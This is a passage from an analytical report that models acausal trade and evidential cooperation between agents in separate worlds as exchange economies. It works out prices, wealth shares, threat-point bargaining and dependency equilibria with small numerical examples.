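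| Belief that another player is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

In the logarithmic case, an agent who assigns a probability of 1/10 to the other type spends a tenth of her resources on it. If she has a billion units, that tenth still produces about 89% of the utility of the full billion. The partner therefore turns up less often, but what she gives is worth nearly as much when she does. With r units, trade stops only when the probability falls to 1/r, or one in a billion here. A modeler therefore can't work out how much trade a low probability removes without knowing the traders' utility functions.

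Distant agents form these probabilities without any information about the particular trader. A commenter in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* stresses that an agent knows only what she can deduce about her partner from her general model of the universe. The commenter considers the usual story, in which two agents model each other in detail, deeply misleading because there are far too many possible partners and no one gives her a description of the right one.

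An unusual agent therefore cannot make herself known to distant agents, as Armstrong points out. In his example, one member of a population of humans who all want the same thing gains control of all their resources, and by coincidence she makes decisions in a way that has nothing in common with how the others do. Distant agents base their expectations on humans in general, and her choice is no evidence about what they will choose. She therefore loses nothing they would have given her if she keeps everything, but she also can't use her resources to buy anything from them. The other humans couldn't appoint such a person to exploit this, because distant agents could foresee that plan.

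A trader's own existence might persuade her that agents like her are more common than she had thought. Only agents of her type can draw this conclusion from their own existence, and they already want what she wants. Armstrong acknowledges that if every agent is unusual enough and their goals differ enough, there may be no acausal trade.

### Infinitely many worlds

If infinitely many worlds belong to type 1 and infinitely many to type 2, a modeler may not be able to say which type is more common. Half of the worlds belong to type 1 if a list alternates between the types, but two thirds do if it puts two type 1 worlds before each type 2 world, even though both lists contain the same worlds. The modeler therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice determines who is rich. *Acausal trade* assumes a finite number of agents for a related reason, which is that nobody knows how to rank outcomes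 across infinitely many disconnected regions. Treutlein also assumes finitely many agents, while granting that an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL. Treutlein expects solutions to the ethical puzzles about infinity to leave the conclusions intact, and worries more that a continuum of value systems could raise new problems.

Traders who disagree about the measure, meaning the weights on universes, may still be able to trade, and *Universes can specialize* lists such disagreement as a possible source of gains. Suppose each of two owners gives her own world a weight of 0.2 and the other's world a weight of 0.8. If each uses her resources for what the other wants, both get a utility of 0.8 per unit of resource instead of 0.2. Disagreement discourages trade if each gives the greater weight to her own world.

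The first welfare theorem, which says that every Walrasian equilibrium is Pareto optimal, can also fail in infinite economies. *The Economics of Hilbert's Hotel* (Hellwig, 2023) gives an example based on the mathematician David Hilbert's imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms. Guest 1 owns room 1, guest 2 owns room 2, and so on. Each guest likes the next room twice as much as her own and has no use for any other. If each room costs three times as much as the one before, no guest finds the next room worth its price, so everyone stays put and the market clears. Yet all the guests would be better off if each moved up one room, leaving room 1 empty.

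The theorem's proof reaches a contradiction by showing that the new bundles cost more in total than the endowments. In the hotel, the prices 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on have an infinite sum, and so do the costs of the new rooms. Neither total exceeds the other, so there is no contradiction. If guests instead like the next room half as much as their own, prices that fall by a third from each room to the next keep them in place. All the rooms together are then worth 3, the proof works, and the allocation is Pareto optimal.

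Economists first encountered this problem in models of overlapping generations, where people live for two periods and new people are born in every period, forever. Shell, in *Overlapping Generations*, recalls showing in 1971 that the endless horizon alone causes the inefficiency. Each person's wealth is finite even when society's is not. His later work with Yves Balasko showed that these equilibria are still optimal in a weaker sense, in which only changes to finitely many goods count as improvements. Likewise, a finite group of guests in the hotel can move up only if someone outside the group gives up a room. Geanakoplos, in *Overlapping Generations Models of General Equilibrium*, identifies indeterminacy as another difference from the standard model. Indeterminacy is at least as troubling for trade between worlds, because much of the case for prices was that separate traders could all compute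 the same ones.

Grouping agents can prevent the inefficiency. Prescott, in *Macro Theory III*, shows that the disputed step in the proof holds whenever the number of types is finite, provided that prices assign a proper value to every bundle. Hellwig notes that if the hotel belonged to a king with an infinite retinue, and only the king's preferences mattered, there would be no inefficiency. A model with a few value systems spread over infinitely many worlds therefore avoids the inefficiency if each value system is one trader and the measure makes its total endowment finite. If the total were infinite, the trader could afford everything, so her budget constraint would not limit her.

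### What a trader has after refusing

In a textbook exchange economy, a trader who refuses to trade consumes her own endowment, so her utility doesn't depend on what the others do. If Alice cares about other worlds, she can still refuse to trade and control how her own 10 units are used, but her utility also depends on what Bob does with his 5. The modeler must therefore specify what everyone does without trade. Treutlein finds this hard to settle for ECL, because there are no negotiations that could break down.

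The natural choice of fallback is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's action is best for her given what the others do. In this equilibrium, if utilities are additively separable, each player serves her own values in her own world. John Nash proposed another fallback in 1953, now known as the threat point. Each player chooses what she would do without a deal so as to get the best possible deal, even if carrying it out would hurt her.

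Treutlein compares the two in a small game. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| b2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The Nash equilibrium is b2 with a2, where each player gets 3. With that as the threat point, the Nash bargaining solution gives each player 4. But player 2 can threaten to play a3, which would reduce her own payoff to 2 and leave player 1 with −3 at best, so the threat point becomes (−3, 2). Treutlein gives the resulting bargain as (5.5, 2.75), which are gains over the threat point. The actual payoffs are 2.5 for player 1 and 4.75 for player 2, so player 1 gets less than the 3 she would get in the Nash equilibrium without any bargain.

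These payoffs don't split into a separate contribution from each player, so the game doesn't describe two isolated worlds with additively separable utilities. But threats can also work in such worlds. Suppose each of two owners can produce 1 unit of utility for herself or 3 for the other. Each gets 1 without trade and 3 if they help each other. Now suppose owner 2 can also do something that gives her 0.5 and lowers owner 1's utility by 10, perhaps because it creates suffering that owner 1 wants to prevent. If this is owner 2's fallback, owner 2 gets 3.75 in the Nash bargaining solution and owner 1 gets only 0.75, which is less than she would get if nobody traded.

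A market computed from resources alone leaves out owner 2's option to threaten to create suffering. If the modeler adds "not creating suffering" to the list of goods and lets owner 2 sell it, the threat becomes part of owner 2's wealth. The modeler's choice of endowments therefore determines whether a trader can demand goods in return for not harming others. As Treutlein notes, any line between extortion and fair trade depends on a choice of default outcome.

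Treutlein doubts that threats should count in ECL, because there are no explicit threats, people often can't commit to carrying one out, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. But if hypothetical bargaining is relevant to agents who never bargain, hypothetical threats might be relevant too. Treutlein also proves that the bargain based on the threat point can be a dependency equilibrium, so requiring a dependency equilibrium doesn't rule that bargain out. Using the Nash equilibrium as the fallback has a different problem: two players who cooperate can harm a third and leave her with less than her Nash equilibrium payoff. For an exchange economy, the Nash equilibrium still seems the better assumption, since it gives each trader what she can achieve with her own resources and no income from harming others.

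### Deals from behind a veil of ignorance

All of these endowments belong to agents who know who they are. Another approach is to base endowments on what the agents would have agreed to before learning their values, their world or their wealth, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Suppose a fair coin decided whether Alice would have 10 units and Bob 5, or the reverse. Before the toss, each would expect 7.5 units on average, and they could agree that each would own 7.5 units whatever the result. If Alice then received the 10 units, honouring the agreement would mean giving Bob 2.5 of them, a quarter of what she has.

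*Universes can specialize* suggests that such deals might shift power away from preferences that happen to be common in valuable universes, or away from people who happen to be powerful within one. They could also give a value system more power in futures where more is at stake for it. The paper calls all this "disanalogous" to a market of individuals who own resources and trade them.

A related proposal keeps more of the actual distribution of power. In *Counterfactual trade*, owencb (2015) suggests that someone might trade with the people in an imagined situation where positions are reversed, which would lead her to treat others as she would like to be treated. owencb compares this to a veil of ignorance, but with more weight on agents who have more power to affect the world and less on those who wouldn't trade. A commenter objected that reversed positions can be hard to define, since a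 slave owner in the early nineteenth century could hardly have swapped places with a slave without both becoming completely different people. owencb agreed that the idea is underspecified, and expected less trade where the reversal is harder to imagine.

*Acausal trade* excludes deals behind the veil from the start, because they could reduce the whole subject to maximizing one universal utility function. Armstrong (2017), in another post titled *Acausal trade*, defends the exclusion with the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a much larger sum to anyone it predicts would have paid on tails. Someone who hears of the game beforehand profits by becoming the kind of person who pays, but someone who first hears of it after the coin has landed tails gains nothing by paying. Armstrong argues that an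 agent who might never have existed is always in the second position, because she couldn't commit to anything before she existed.

His two-agent model shows how much an agent who exists would expect to lose under such insurance. Suppose again that each agent has a 10% chance of existing. Before either exists, the best plan is for each to give 1 unit if she exists, counting benefits to her values even if she never does. The plan is worth 0.1 · 1 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 to each. But an agent who finds that she exists loses 0.5 for certain by giving and still expects only 0.1 in return, a net loss of 0.4. Without the plan, she would give 0.1 units and expect to gain 0.005.

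Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent may have reason to comply if she might be a simulation run to negotiate the deal before the real agent exists, or if a large network of other agents enforces the deal. She also has reason to comply if the worlds where she never existed are real and she cares about them, but Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade. In that case, the 10% is a measure rather than a probability, and giving 1 unit is the best policy for her type even after she knows she exists.

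Treutlein takes a position between the two approaches. Agents judge a deal by what they believe after learning their own type, so no one has to accept a loss for the sake of someone she might have been. Prior probabilities are used only as weights in the Nash bargaining solution, where a type with a higher prior counts for more. With these weights, splitting a type into two identical halves leaves the outcome unchanged. The same is true in an exchange economy, because each half brings half of the type's endowment to the market.

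## Computing prices in two small economies

Once a modeler has settled what the goods are and who owns them, she can look for prices at which the market clears. Alice and Bob are a convenient first example because Treutlein specifies what each of them owns and wants. Treutlein uses the example to study bargaining and doesn't compute prices for it. The price calculations for Alice and Bob, and for the logarithmic economy that follows, are this report's own.

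### Alice and Bob at market prices

As before, Alice owns 10 units in world 1 and has linear returns. Bob owns 5 units in world 2 and has a utility of √(2y₁) + √(2y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the units that go to his cause in worlds 1 and 2. Neither trader benefits from what serves the other, so the modeler needs only two goods, a unit in world 1 and a unit in world 2. Only relative prices matter, so let a unit in world 2 cost 1 and a unit in world 1 cost r. Alice's endowment is then worth 10r and Bob's 5.

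Alice cares only about how many units she gets, so she buys wherever they are cheaper. If r is below 1, she keeps her own 10 units. If r is above 1, she sells them all and buys 10r units in world 2. If r is 1, any 10 units suit her equally well.

Bob has diminishing returns in each world, so he wants some of both goods. If y units in a world already go to his cause, a little more there adds utility at a rate of 1/√(2y). He gets the most for his money when the last bit he spends adds the same utility in both worlds:

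1/(r · √(2y₁)) = 1/√(2y₂)

It follows that y₂ = r² · y₁. Combining this with his budget constraint, r · y₁ + y₂ = 5, gives

y₁ = 5/(r(1 + r)) and y₂ = 5r/(1 + r)

Here is what the two traders want at three different prices, with the amount in world 1 before the amount in world 2:

| Price r | Alice wants | Bob wants | Total demand (supply is 10 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 and 0 | 3.47 and 2.22 | 13.47 and 2.22 |
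| 1 | any 10 units | 2.5 and 2.5 | 10 and 5, if Alice takes 7.5 and 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 and 12.5 | 1.78 and 2.78 | 1.78 and 15.28 |

Every price below 1 fails, as 0.8 does, because Alice keeps all of world 1 while Bob wants part of it. Every price above 1 fails because Alice alone wants more than 10 units in world 2, which has only 5. The only equilibrium price ratio is therefore 1.

At that price, Bob gives up 2.5 units in his own world and gets 2.5 units in Alice's. His utility rises from √10, about 3.16, to 2√5, about 4.47. Alice gets 7.5 units at home and 2.5 in Bob's world, so her utility is 10, exactly what it was without trade. Of all the efficient splits that leave neither trader worse off, the market outcome is the best for Bob and the worst for Alice. (The Nash bargaining solution, by contrast, would give her about 11.3.)

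Alice gains nothing because her own indifference sets the price. She is willing to swap units one for one, so everyone trades at that rate, and she ends up with as many units as before. The economist Foley points out that the definition of Walrasian equilibrium assumes that all trading happens at the final prices, so each trader's final bundle is worth as much as her endowment. Foley contrasts this with real markets, where traders can discover the equilibrium prices only by dealing with one another. The assumption seems less unrealistic for Alice and Bob, who can't deal with each other and must each work out the terms before acting.

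A buyer with diminishing returns usually does better than Alice, because the price such a buyer pays for every unit is only what the last one is worth to them. Singh (2004), in *Nash Bargaining versus Market Outcomes*, calculates this gain for an exchange economy in which traders have diminishing returns to one good and constant returns to another, which serves as money. Everyone who buys or sells the first good gains, and among traders with identical preferences, those who trade the most gain the most. Alice trades as much as Bob but gains nothing, because every unit she receives is worth exactly as much to her as the unit she gives up.

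Her indifference also means that the price alone doesn't determine her choice. At r = 1 she would be just as happy to spend all 10 of her units on herself, and then the market wouldn't clear. Treutlein describes a similar problem in bargaining. If each of two players can turn her own utility into the other's one for one, many combinations of actions lead to the same compromise. If the players aim at different combinations, one of them can end up worse off than with no deal. Here Bob's diminishing returns remove the ambiguity, because he wants exactly 2.5 units in each world. Alice can calculate this and take what remains.

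### Fewer resources for Alice, or more worlds

Alice's indifference sets the price only while some of the units in world 1 still go to her. Suppose she owns just 1 unit and Bob owns 6. At a price of 1, Bob would want 3 units in world 1, which has only one, so r must be above 1. Alice then sells her unit for r units in world 2. Bob gets her unit and keeps the other 6 − r units in world 2. His rule y₂ = r² · y₁ becomes 6 − r = r², which gives r = 2.

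Alice now ends up with 2 units instead of 1, which doubles her utility. Bob gets 1 unit in world 1 and 4 in world 2, so his utility rises from about 3.46 to about 4.24. Alice gains here, though she gained nothing when she owned 10 units, because Bob now wants more of her good than exists. In this two-world economy, she gains from trade only if she owns less than half as much as Bob.

All of world 1's resource now goes to Bob's cause. If a little of it were moved to Alice's, Bob would lose about 0.71 units of utility for each unit Alice gained, compared with about 0.35 in world 2. Such a difference usually means that both traders could gain by shifting resources towards Bob in world 1 and towards Alice in world 2, but here Bob's cause already gets everything in world 1. *What's A "Market"?* treats full specialization as a corner case in which a world's trade-off rate is a range instead of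 a single number.

A larger economy keeps Alice's 10 units and Bob's 5 and adds two worlds with 10 units each, whose owners are of Alice's type. Bob's utility is now the sum of four square roots, one for each world. All four prices must again be equal, because if units in one world cost more than units elsewhere, no one of Alice's type would buy any there, and Bob would not want to spend enough to buy them all. He therefore buys 1.25 units in each world and reaches a utility of 4√1.25, about 4.47. The three owners of Alice's type have 30 units in total both before and after trade.

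If there are n worlds and Bob owns one of them, his utility at equilibrium is √(10n), which is 10 for ten worlds. His wealth is always 5, but additional worlds give him more places to spend a first unit, and he keeps the whole benefit. More owners like Bob wouldn't help Alice either. If Alice owns one world and nine owners like Bob have one each, the Bobs own 45 units in total and want 4.5 in each world. Every world has at least that much, so the price ratio is still 1.

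### An economy with logarithmic returns

In the second economy, every trader has logarithmic returns in every world. The traders also agree on a measure μ_j for each world j, and the measures add up to 1. If s_ij is the amount of resource in world j that goes to trader i's cause, her utility is

U_i = μ_1 · log s_i1 + μ_2 · log s_i2 + … + μ_n · log s_in

A single "world" in this formula can also stand for a group of similar worlds. Then μ_j is the group's share of all worlds, s_ij is an amount per world, and p_j is the price of one unit in every world in the group.

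One more unit in world j is worth μ_j/s_ij to trader i. She spends her money best when the last bit of it adds the same utility everywhere, so μ_j/s_ij must equal the price p_j times some constant that is the same for all worlds. Rearranging, p_j · s_ij, which is what she spends in world j, is proportional to μ_j. Because the measures add up to 1, a trader with wealth m_i spends

p_j · s_ij = μ_j · m_i

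If a world has a measure of 0.2, each trader spends a fifth of her wealth there, whatever the prices are.

Next, add up what all the traders spend in world j. If M is everyone's wealth combined, the total is μ_j · M. When the market clears, the traders have bought all R_j units in that world, so

p_j · R_j = μ_j · M

The whole stock of resource in world j is therefore worth a share μ_j of all wealth, regardless of its size R_j. If the world had twice as many units, each would cost half as much. A trader's share of total wealth equals the combined measure of the worlds she owns, however rich those worlds are. Since all traders divide their spending in the same way, she also gets that share of the resources in every world.

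Suppose two worlds have equal measure, and the owner of world 1 has 10 units while the owner of world 2 has 5. A unit in world 2 costs twice as much as a unit in world 1, so the two endowments are worth the same, and each owner ends up with 5 units in world 1 and 2.5 in world 2. The owner of world 1 trades 5 units there for 2.5 units in world 2.

If world 1 has a measure of 0.2 instead, its owner gets 2 units there and 1 unit in world 2, which is a fifth of each world's resources. If world 1 also has 10,000 units, its owner still gets only 1 unit in world 2. She gets 2,000 units at home, so the additional resources benefit her, but four fifths of them go to the cause of world 2's owner, who owns 5 units.

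With equal measures, each owner ends up with 7.5 units, as in the earlier deal behind a veil of ignorance, but without any prior agreement.

Economists know a similar result from international trade. In *International Risk-Sharing and Commodity Prices*, Berka, Crucini and Wang (2011) describe a 1991 model by Cole and Obstfeld in which countries specialize in different products and buyers' demand responds to prices as it does here. A country that produces less sells at a higher price, which can remove the need for countries to agree in advance to share their risks.

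Berka and colleagues extend the model to more countries than commodities. Prices then insure countries against bad luck that affects a commodity, but not against bad luck that affects only one country. The same limit would apply to worlds whose units buyers regard as interchangeable. If one of these worlds were poor, its units would cost no more than those of the others, so its owner would be poor too. Prices also don't protect anyone against owning worlds of low measure.

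### Two assumptions behind the logarithmic result

If utility is log s, a trader whose cause gets nothing in even one world is infinitely badly off without trade, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A modeler can avoid this by using log(1 + s), which is zero when s is zero. With equal measures and endowments of 10 and 5 units, a unit in world 2 then costs 12/7 as much as a unit in world 1, and the owner of the richer world has about 54% of the wealth, compared with half under log s. Trade raises the richer owner's utility by about 32% and the poorer owner's by about 63%.

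If world 1 has a million units and world 2 still has 5, the owner of world 1 has about 58% of the wealth. She gives up roughly 429,000 units at home and receives 3 units in world 2. Her utility still rises by about 6%, because another doubling at home adds no more to it than going from 1 unit to 3 does in world 2. The other owner's utility becomes nearly eight times what it was.

The traders must also agree on the measure. Suppose returns are logarithmic, but owner 1 gives world 1 a weight of 0.6 while owner 2 gives it 0.3. Owner 1 then spends 40% of her wealth in world 2, and owner 2 spends 30% of hers in world 1. These two amounts must be equal for the market to clear, so owner 1 has three quarters of owner 2's wealth, or about 43% of the total. Purchasing power then depends on how much weight each owner gives to the other's world, and the owner who gives it more weight is poorer.

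### How the speed of diminishing returns determines wealth

A more general formula covers both linear and logarithmic returns, as well as many others. Let a trader's utility from s units in world j be

μ_j · s^(1−σ)/(1 − σ)

and let μ_j · log s take its place when σ is 1. The number σ measures how quickly returns diminish. When the amount that already goes to a cause doubles, the value of one more unit falls to 1/2^σ of what it was. With σ = 0 returns are constant, and with σ = 1/2 they follow a square root.

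Suppose all traders have the same σ, and it is above zero. Trader i then buys in each world until

μ_j · s_ij^(−σ) = λ_i · p_j

where λ_i is the utility she gets from her last bit of money. Dividing one trader's equation by another's removes both the measure and the price, so the ratio between what the two traders get is the same in every world. Each trader therefore gets the same fraction of every world's resources. Prices must then be proportional to μ_j · R_j^(−σ), and the whole stock of world j is worth an amount proportional to

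μ_j · R_j^(1−σ)

With σ = 0, prices are simply proportional to measure, which gives the same formula. The following table shows the share of total wealth that the owner of world 1 has when two worlds have equal measure:

| σ | Value of one more unit after the amount doubles | Owner 1's share with 10 units against 5 | Owner 1's share with 5,000 units against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 67% | 99.9% |
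| 1/2 (square root) | 71% | 59% | 97% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 0.1% |

How much resources and measure each contribute to wealth therefore depends on how fast returns diminish. With constant returns, wealth is measure times resources per world, so a unit counts the same wherever it is. With logarithmic returns, only measure counts. When σ is between 0 and 1, both count, but each additional unit in a world adds less to its owner's wealth than the one before.

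When returns diminish even faster, additional resources make their owner poorer. With σ = 2, the owner of 10 units gets 3.33 units in world 1 and 1.67 in world 2. If her world had only 5 units, she would get 2.5 in each, which gives her higher utility. A modeler who chooses such a utility function because it seems to give large quantities suitably little weight may not notice that it also makes the owners of rich worlds poor.

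### Traders with different returns

The table assumes that everyone's returns diminish at the same rate. A single trader with linear values can change the result for all the others. Suppose Bob has logarithmic returns and owns 5 units, Alice has linear returns and owns 10, and their worlds have equal measure. Alice will again swap units one for one, so the price ratio is 1 and Bob gets 2.5 units in each world. This gives him a third of all the resources, whereas dividing them by measure would give him half.

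This holds only if Alice has enough resources. If she owns 1 unit and Bob owns 6, he spends half his wealth in world 1 whatever the price, which raises the price of her unit to 3. If she owned only a hundredth of a unit, it would sell for the same total, and she would still get 3 units in Bob's world.

A modeler therefore needs to know whether rich traders with linear values exist. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* says that linear preferences are reasonably likely. It also says that if everyone has them, most kinds of moral trade (trade between people with different moral views) would probably work less well, except for jointly funding things that everyone values. Armstrong considers agents particularly easy to trade with if they simply want as much as possible of something, since a partner only has to make more of it. Both views fit the case of Alice. She is easy to trade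 with because she accepts a unit in any world, but trading at market prices leaves her no better off. If Bob were linear too, neither of them would gain anything.

Linear traders can gain when their worlds are good at making different things. In the earlier economy of widgets and diamonds, each owner gets ten times as much from a unit in the other's world as from a unit in her own, so at any price ratio between 1/10 and 10 she wants to spend her whole budget there. With 10 units in world 1 and 5 in world 2, the market clears when a unit in world 2 costs twice as much as a unit in world 1. Owner 1 gets 50 diamonds instead of 10, and owner 2 gets 100 widgets instead of 5.

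Both owners are equally wealthy at these prices, as they would be with logarithmic returns, even though their values are linear. The price of a world's units falls as their number grows because the buyer has no good substitute for them. The price of world 1's units stops falling once world 1 has more than ten times as many units as world 2. Owner 1 would then rather make some of her own diamonds than give more than 10 of her units for one unit in world 2, and, like Alice, she gains nothing from the trade.

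## Making traders pay without delivery or contracts

A baker gives bread only to customers who pay, so a customer's budget limits how much she can get. Nothing enforces budgets this way between Alice's world and Bob's, and neither of them would ever learn that the other had defaulted. At the market prices calculated earlier, Alice spends 2.5 of her 10 units on Bob's cause, and Bob spends 2.5 of his 5 on hers. If Alice kept all 10 units and Bob still did his part, she would have 12.5 instead of 10. If Bob kept all 5 and Alice still did hers, his utility would be about 5.40 instead of 4.47.

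### Why independent traders give nothing

Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's choice has no connection with hers. Her utility is the sum of what she does for herself in her own world and what Bob does for her in his. Bob's choice adds the same amount to each of her options, so it can't affect which one is best. She therefore spends all 10 units on herself, and Bob reasons the same way.

Treutlein proves this for any number of players who are unsure of one another's types. The proof uses the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for her given her beliefs about the others' types, and treats her own action as no evidence about their actions. If utilities are additively separable and depend only on types and actions, every player then serves her own values in her own world and ignores everyone else. Announcing prices doesn't change this. Using a correlated equilibrium,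 in which players' actions may be statistically linked, doesn't change it either, because each player still judges a change of plan as if the others would not change theirs.

Trade therefore requires some connection between what a trader gives and what she can expect to receive. Both prediction and similarity could provide one.

### Prediction and similarity

Prediction is the closer substitute for a baker's refusal to hand over bread without payment. *Universes can specialize* suggests that advanced civilizations could simulate others and cooperate only with those who cooperate. If Alice can predict what Bob will do, she can adopt the policy of spending 2.5 units on his cause if he spends 2.5 on hers, and nothing otherwise. Bob then gets a utility of 4.47 if he cooperates and 3.16 if he doesn't, so he cooperates.

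Similarity gives traders a reason to pay without anyone withholding anything. Bob pays because his decision to pay is evidence that Alice, who reasons as he does, pays too. A remark posted with *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that agents who trade by prediction usually want to verify that a partner is cooperating, while agents who rely on similarity don't. It adds that learning a lot about a partner seems to help with prediction but hurt with similarity. One explanation is that once Bob knows what Alice will do, his own choice gives him no further evidence about it. Oesterheld draws a similar lesson from several examples in which agents do worse because they know more.

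When people reward the cooperation they see, they can gain by looking cooperative, and they get nothing for help that nobody notices. Oesterheld argues that agents who cooperate because they are similar can't exploit each other this way, because an agent who looks for ways to give less has evidence that the others are doing the same. In the widget economy, each owner gets 10 units of what she wants if both devote their whole resource to the other's cause. If both keep back a fifth, owner 1 makes 0.2 diamonds for herself but receives only 8 from owner 2, for a total of 8.2.

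### Dependency equilibrium

Treutlein describes such reasoning with the dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. Treutlein extends it to players with uncertain types and to continuous choices, such as how to divide a resource.

A joint belief about everyone's actions is a dependency equilibrium if every action it gives some probability has at least as high an expected utility for the agent taking it as any of her alternatives. The expected utility of each action is calculated from how likely the others' actions are, according to the belief, if she takes that action.

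If Alice is certain that both players will give, the probability that Bob gives if she takes is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The definition therefore uses a sequence of beliefs that assign every action a positive probability and converge to Alice's actual belief, and it compares the limits of the expected utilities.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player can take $1 for herself or give $3 to the other. Suppose the beliefs in the sequence assign probability 1 − 1/r to both giving and 1/r to both taking, for r = 2, 3, 4, and so on. A player who gives is then sure that the other also gives and expects $3, while a player who takes is sure that the other also takes and expects $1. Giving is better at every step, and the beliefs approach certainty that both give as r grows, so mutual giving is a dependency equilibrium.

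Mutual taking is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is one. Another is the belief that both give with probability 1/3, both take with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/6. Under this belief, someone who gives has a 2/3 chance of receiving $3, while someone who takes has $1 for certain and a 1/3 chance of receiving $3, so both choices have an expected value of $2.

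Dependency equilibrium doesn't create the link between the players. Treutlein shows that if the beliefs in the sequence treat the players' actions as independent, the only dependency equilibria are the Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which nobody trades.

Even a perfect link between players' choices may not make cooperation worthwhile when there are few players. In another of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of utility for each type, and one who defects produces 3 for her own type and none for the other. Suppose everyone makes the same choice. With one other player, cooperating is worth 4 to her and defecting 4.5, because what she produces for her own type makes up so much of the total. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18. Cooperating is better once there are more than two other players.

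### What the folk theorem allows

Spohn proved a result for two players that Treutlein generalizes and calls a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. Any plan for what every type does is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The proof constructs a belief in which everyone almost certainly follows the plan, and with the small remaining probability everyone plays the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. An agent who considers departing from the plan must then conclude that the others have also departed and are serving only themselves. The plan is at least as good for her as that outcome, so she has no reason to depart.

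The theorem also covers markets, though Treutlein doesn't apply it to them. A trader's own endowment is always within her budget, so a Walrasian equilibrium is never worse for her than keeping what she owns. If every use of resources benefits only one value system, she also keeps what she owns in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so by the theorem the market outcome is a dependency equilibrium.

Many other outcomes are also dependency equilibria. Alice and Bob could settle on any efficient split that leaves neither worse off than without trade, or on a wasteful outcome. If Alice gives 0.5 units and Bob gives 0.6, for example, she has 10.1 units and his utility is about 3.97, so both gain from the trade, although much better deals are available. Treutlein concludes that dependency equilibrium alone does little to narrow down what agents should expect of one another. A modeler can use it to show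 that traders could keep to the market outcome, but needs some other reason to expect them to choose it.

### Prices when the link is imperfect

The folk theorem uses an extreme belief, that if any agent departs, all the others depart too. When the link is weaker, as in the opening prisoner's dilemma, and one agent's helping raises the probability that the other helps by d, help has to be worth more than 1/d times what the helper gives up. In an example from Oesterheld, each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, so d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and help has to be worth more than 5/3 of what the helper gives up.

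At the market prices for Alice and Bob, Alice gives 2.5 units and receives 2.5, so any doubt makes it better for her to keep everything. Trade is still possible, but on different terms. Suppose both traders use the same value of d, and neither expects any help if she refuses to give. Each then values what she buys in the other's world at d times what it would otherwise be worth, as she would if the partner had a probability d of existing.

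Alice now wants 1/d units in Bob's world for each unit she gives up, so a unit in her world must cost 1/d times as much as one in his. At that price, Bob wants 1/d⁴ times as many units at home as in Alice's world. Combining this with his budget gives the amount he buys from her:

5d⁴/(1 + d³)

| Link d | Units Alice gives | Units Bob gives | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 41% |
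| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

Halving a perfect link cuts what Alice gives to about a ninth of what it was. When d is already small, halving it again cuts her giving to about a sixteenth of what it was. Alice still only breaks even in every row. The decline would be less steep if the two worlds were good at making different things, since each unit of help would then benefit the recipient much more than it set back the giver.

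### Paying through third parties

A trader doesn't have to receive help from the agents she helps. Suppose three owners each have one unit of a resource, which produces 1 unit of utility if its owner uses it for herself. The unit in world 1 could instead produce 10 for owner 2, the unit in world 2 could produce 10 for owner 3, and the unit in world 3 could produce 10 for owner 1. All other uses produce nothing. No two owners can make a deal, because in each pair only one can help the other. At equal prices, however, each sells her own unit and buys the one that produces 10 for her.

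Oesterheld uses an example to show why similar agents might keep to such an arrangement. Six participants form a circle, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. If they played repeatedly and could see what the person before them had done, they could reward and punish one another, but a single participant who failed to pass on the reward would break the chain. Similar participants don't need this chain, because one who gives has evidence that the person before her gives too, however many people are in the circle.

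He then replaces the circle with a long list, so the first person can't receive anything and the last can't help anyone. If the participants don't know their positions, each should still give, because there is probably someone before her who reasons as she does. If they know their positions, the first person has no reason to give. The second can predict this and keeps her $2, the third can predict that and keeps hers, and so on down the list until no one gives.

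An exchange economy gives the same result as the version in which positions are known. The first person has no use for anyone else's resources, so she keeps her own at any price. This leaves the second person nothing useful to buy, and so on down the list. The market clears without any trade if each person's resource costs at least two and a half times as much as the next person's. A modeler would have to let the participants make a deal behind a veil of ignorance, before they know their positions, to get the outcome in which everyone gives.

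Oesterheld's argument is therefore more generous than a market to agents with nothing to sell. He thinks cooperators should help such an agent if she would cooperate, because refusing would make others more likely to adopt rules that exclude the cooperators themselves. The only agents he considers safe to exclude are those who don't cooperate on these grounds, since a rule against helping them wouldn't exclude any cooperator.

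### Who keeps the accounts

*Universes can specialize* describes indirect payment as credit. A universe earns credit with diamond lovers by producing diamonds, and spends it to get what it wants elsewhere. On Earth, a bank or a shopkeeper would record such credit and refuse customers who had run out.

Traders in different worlds can keep accounts only through a calculation that each of them can repeat. The equilibrium specifies how many units each world devotes to each cause, and at equilibrium prices the value of what a trader supplies equals the value of what she receives. Nobody can transfer her credit or refuse to honour it later, and her only choice is whether to carry out her part of the plan.

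Indirect payment takes more work for traders who rely on prediction. In the economy with three owners, owner 3 has to make her help for owner 1 depend on whether owner 1 helps owner 2, so she has to predict how owner 1 treats someone else. A mistake about any one owner could stop the whole exchange. Traders who rely on similarity don't have to check anyone, but they still have to arrive at the same plan. If Alice calculates that she owes 2.5 units and Bob calculates that she owes 3, each may honestly believe that their own figure balances the exchange.

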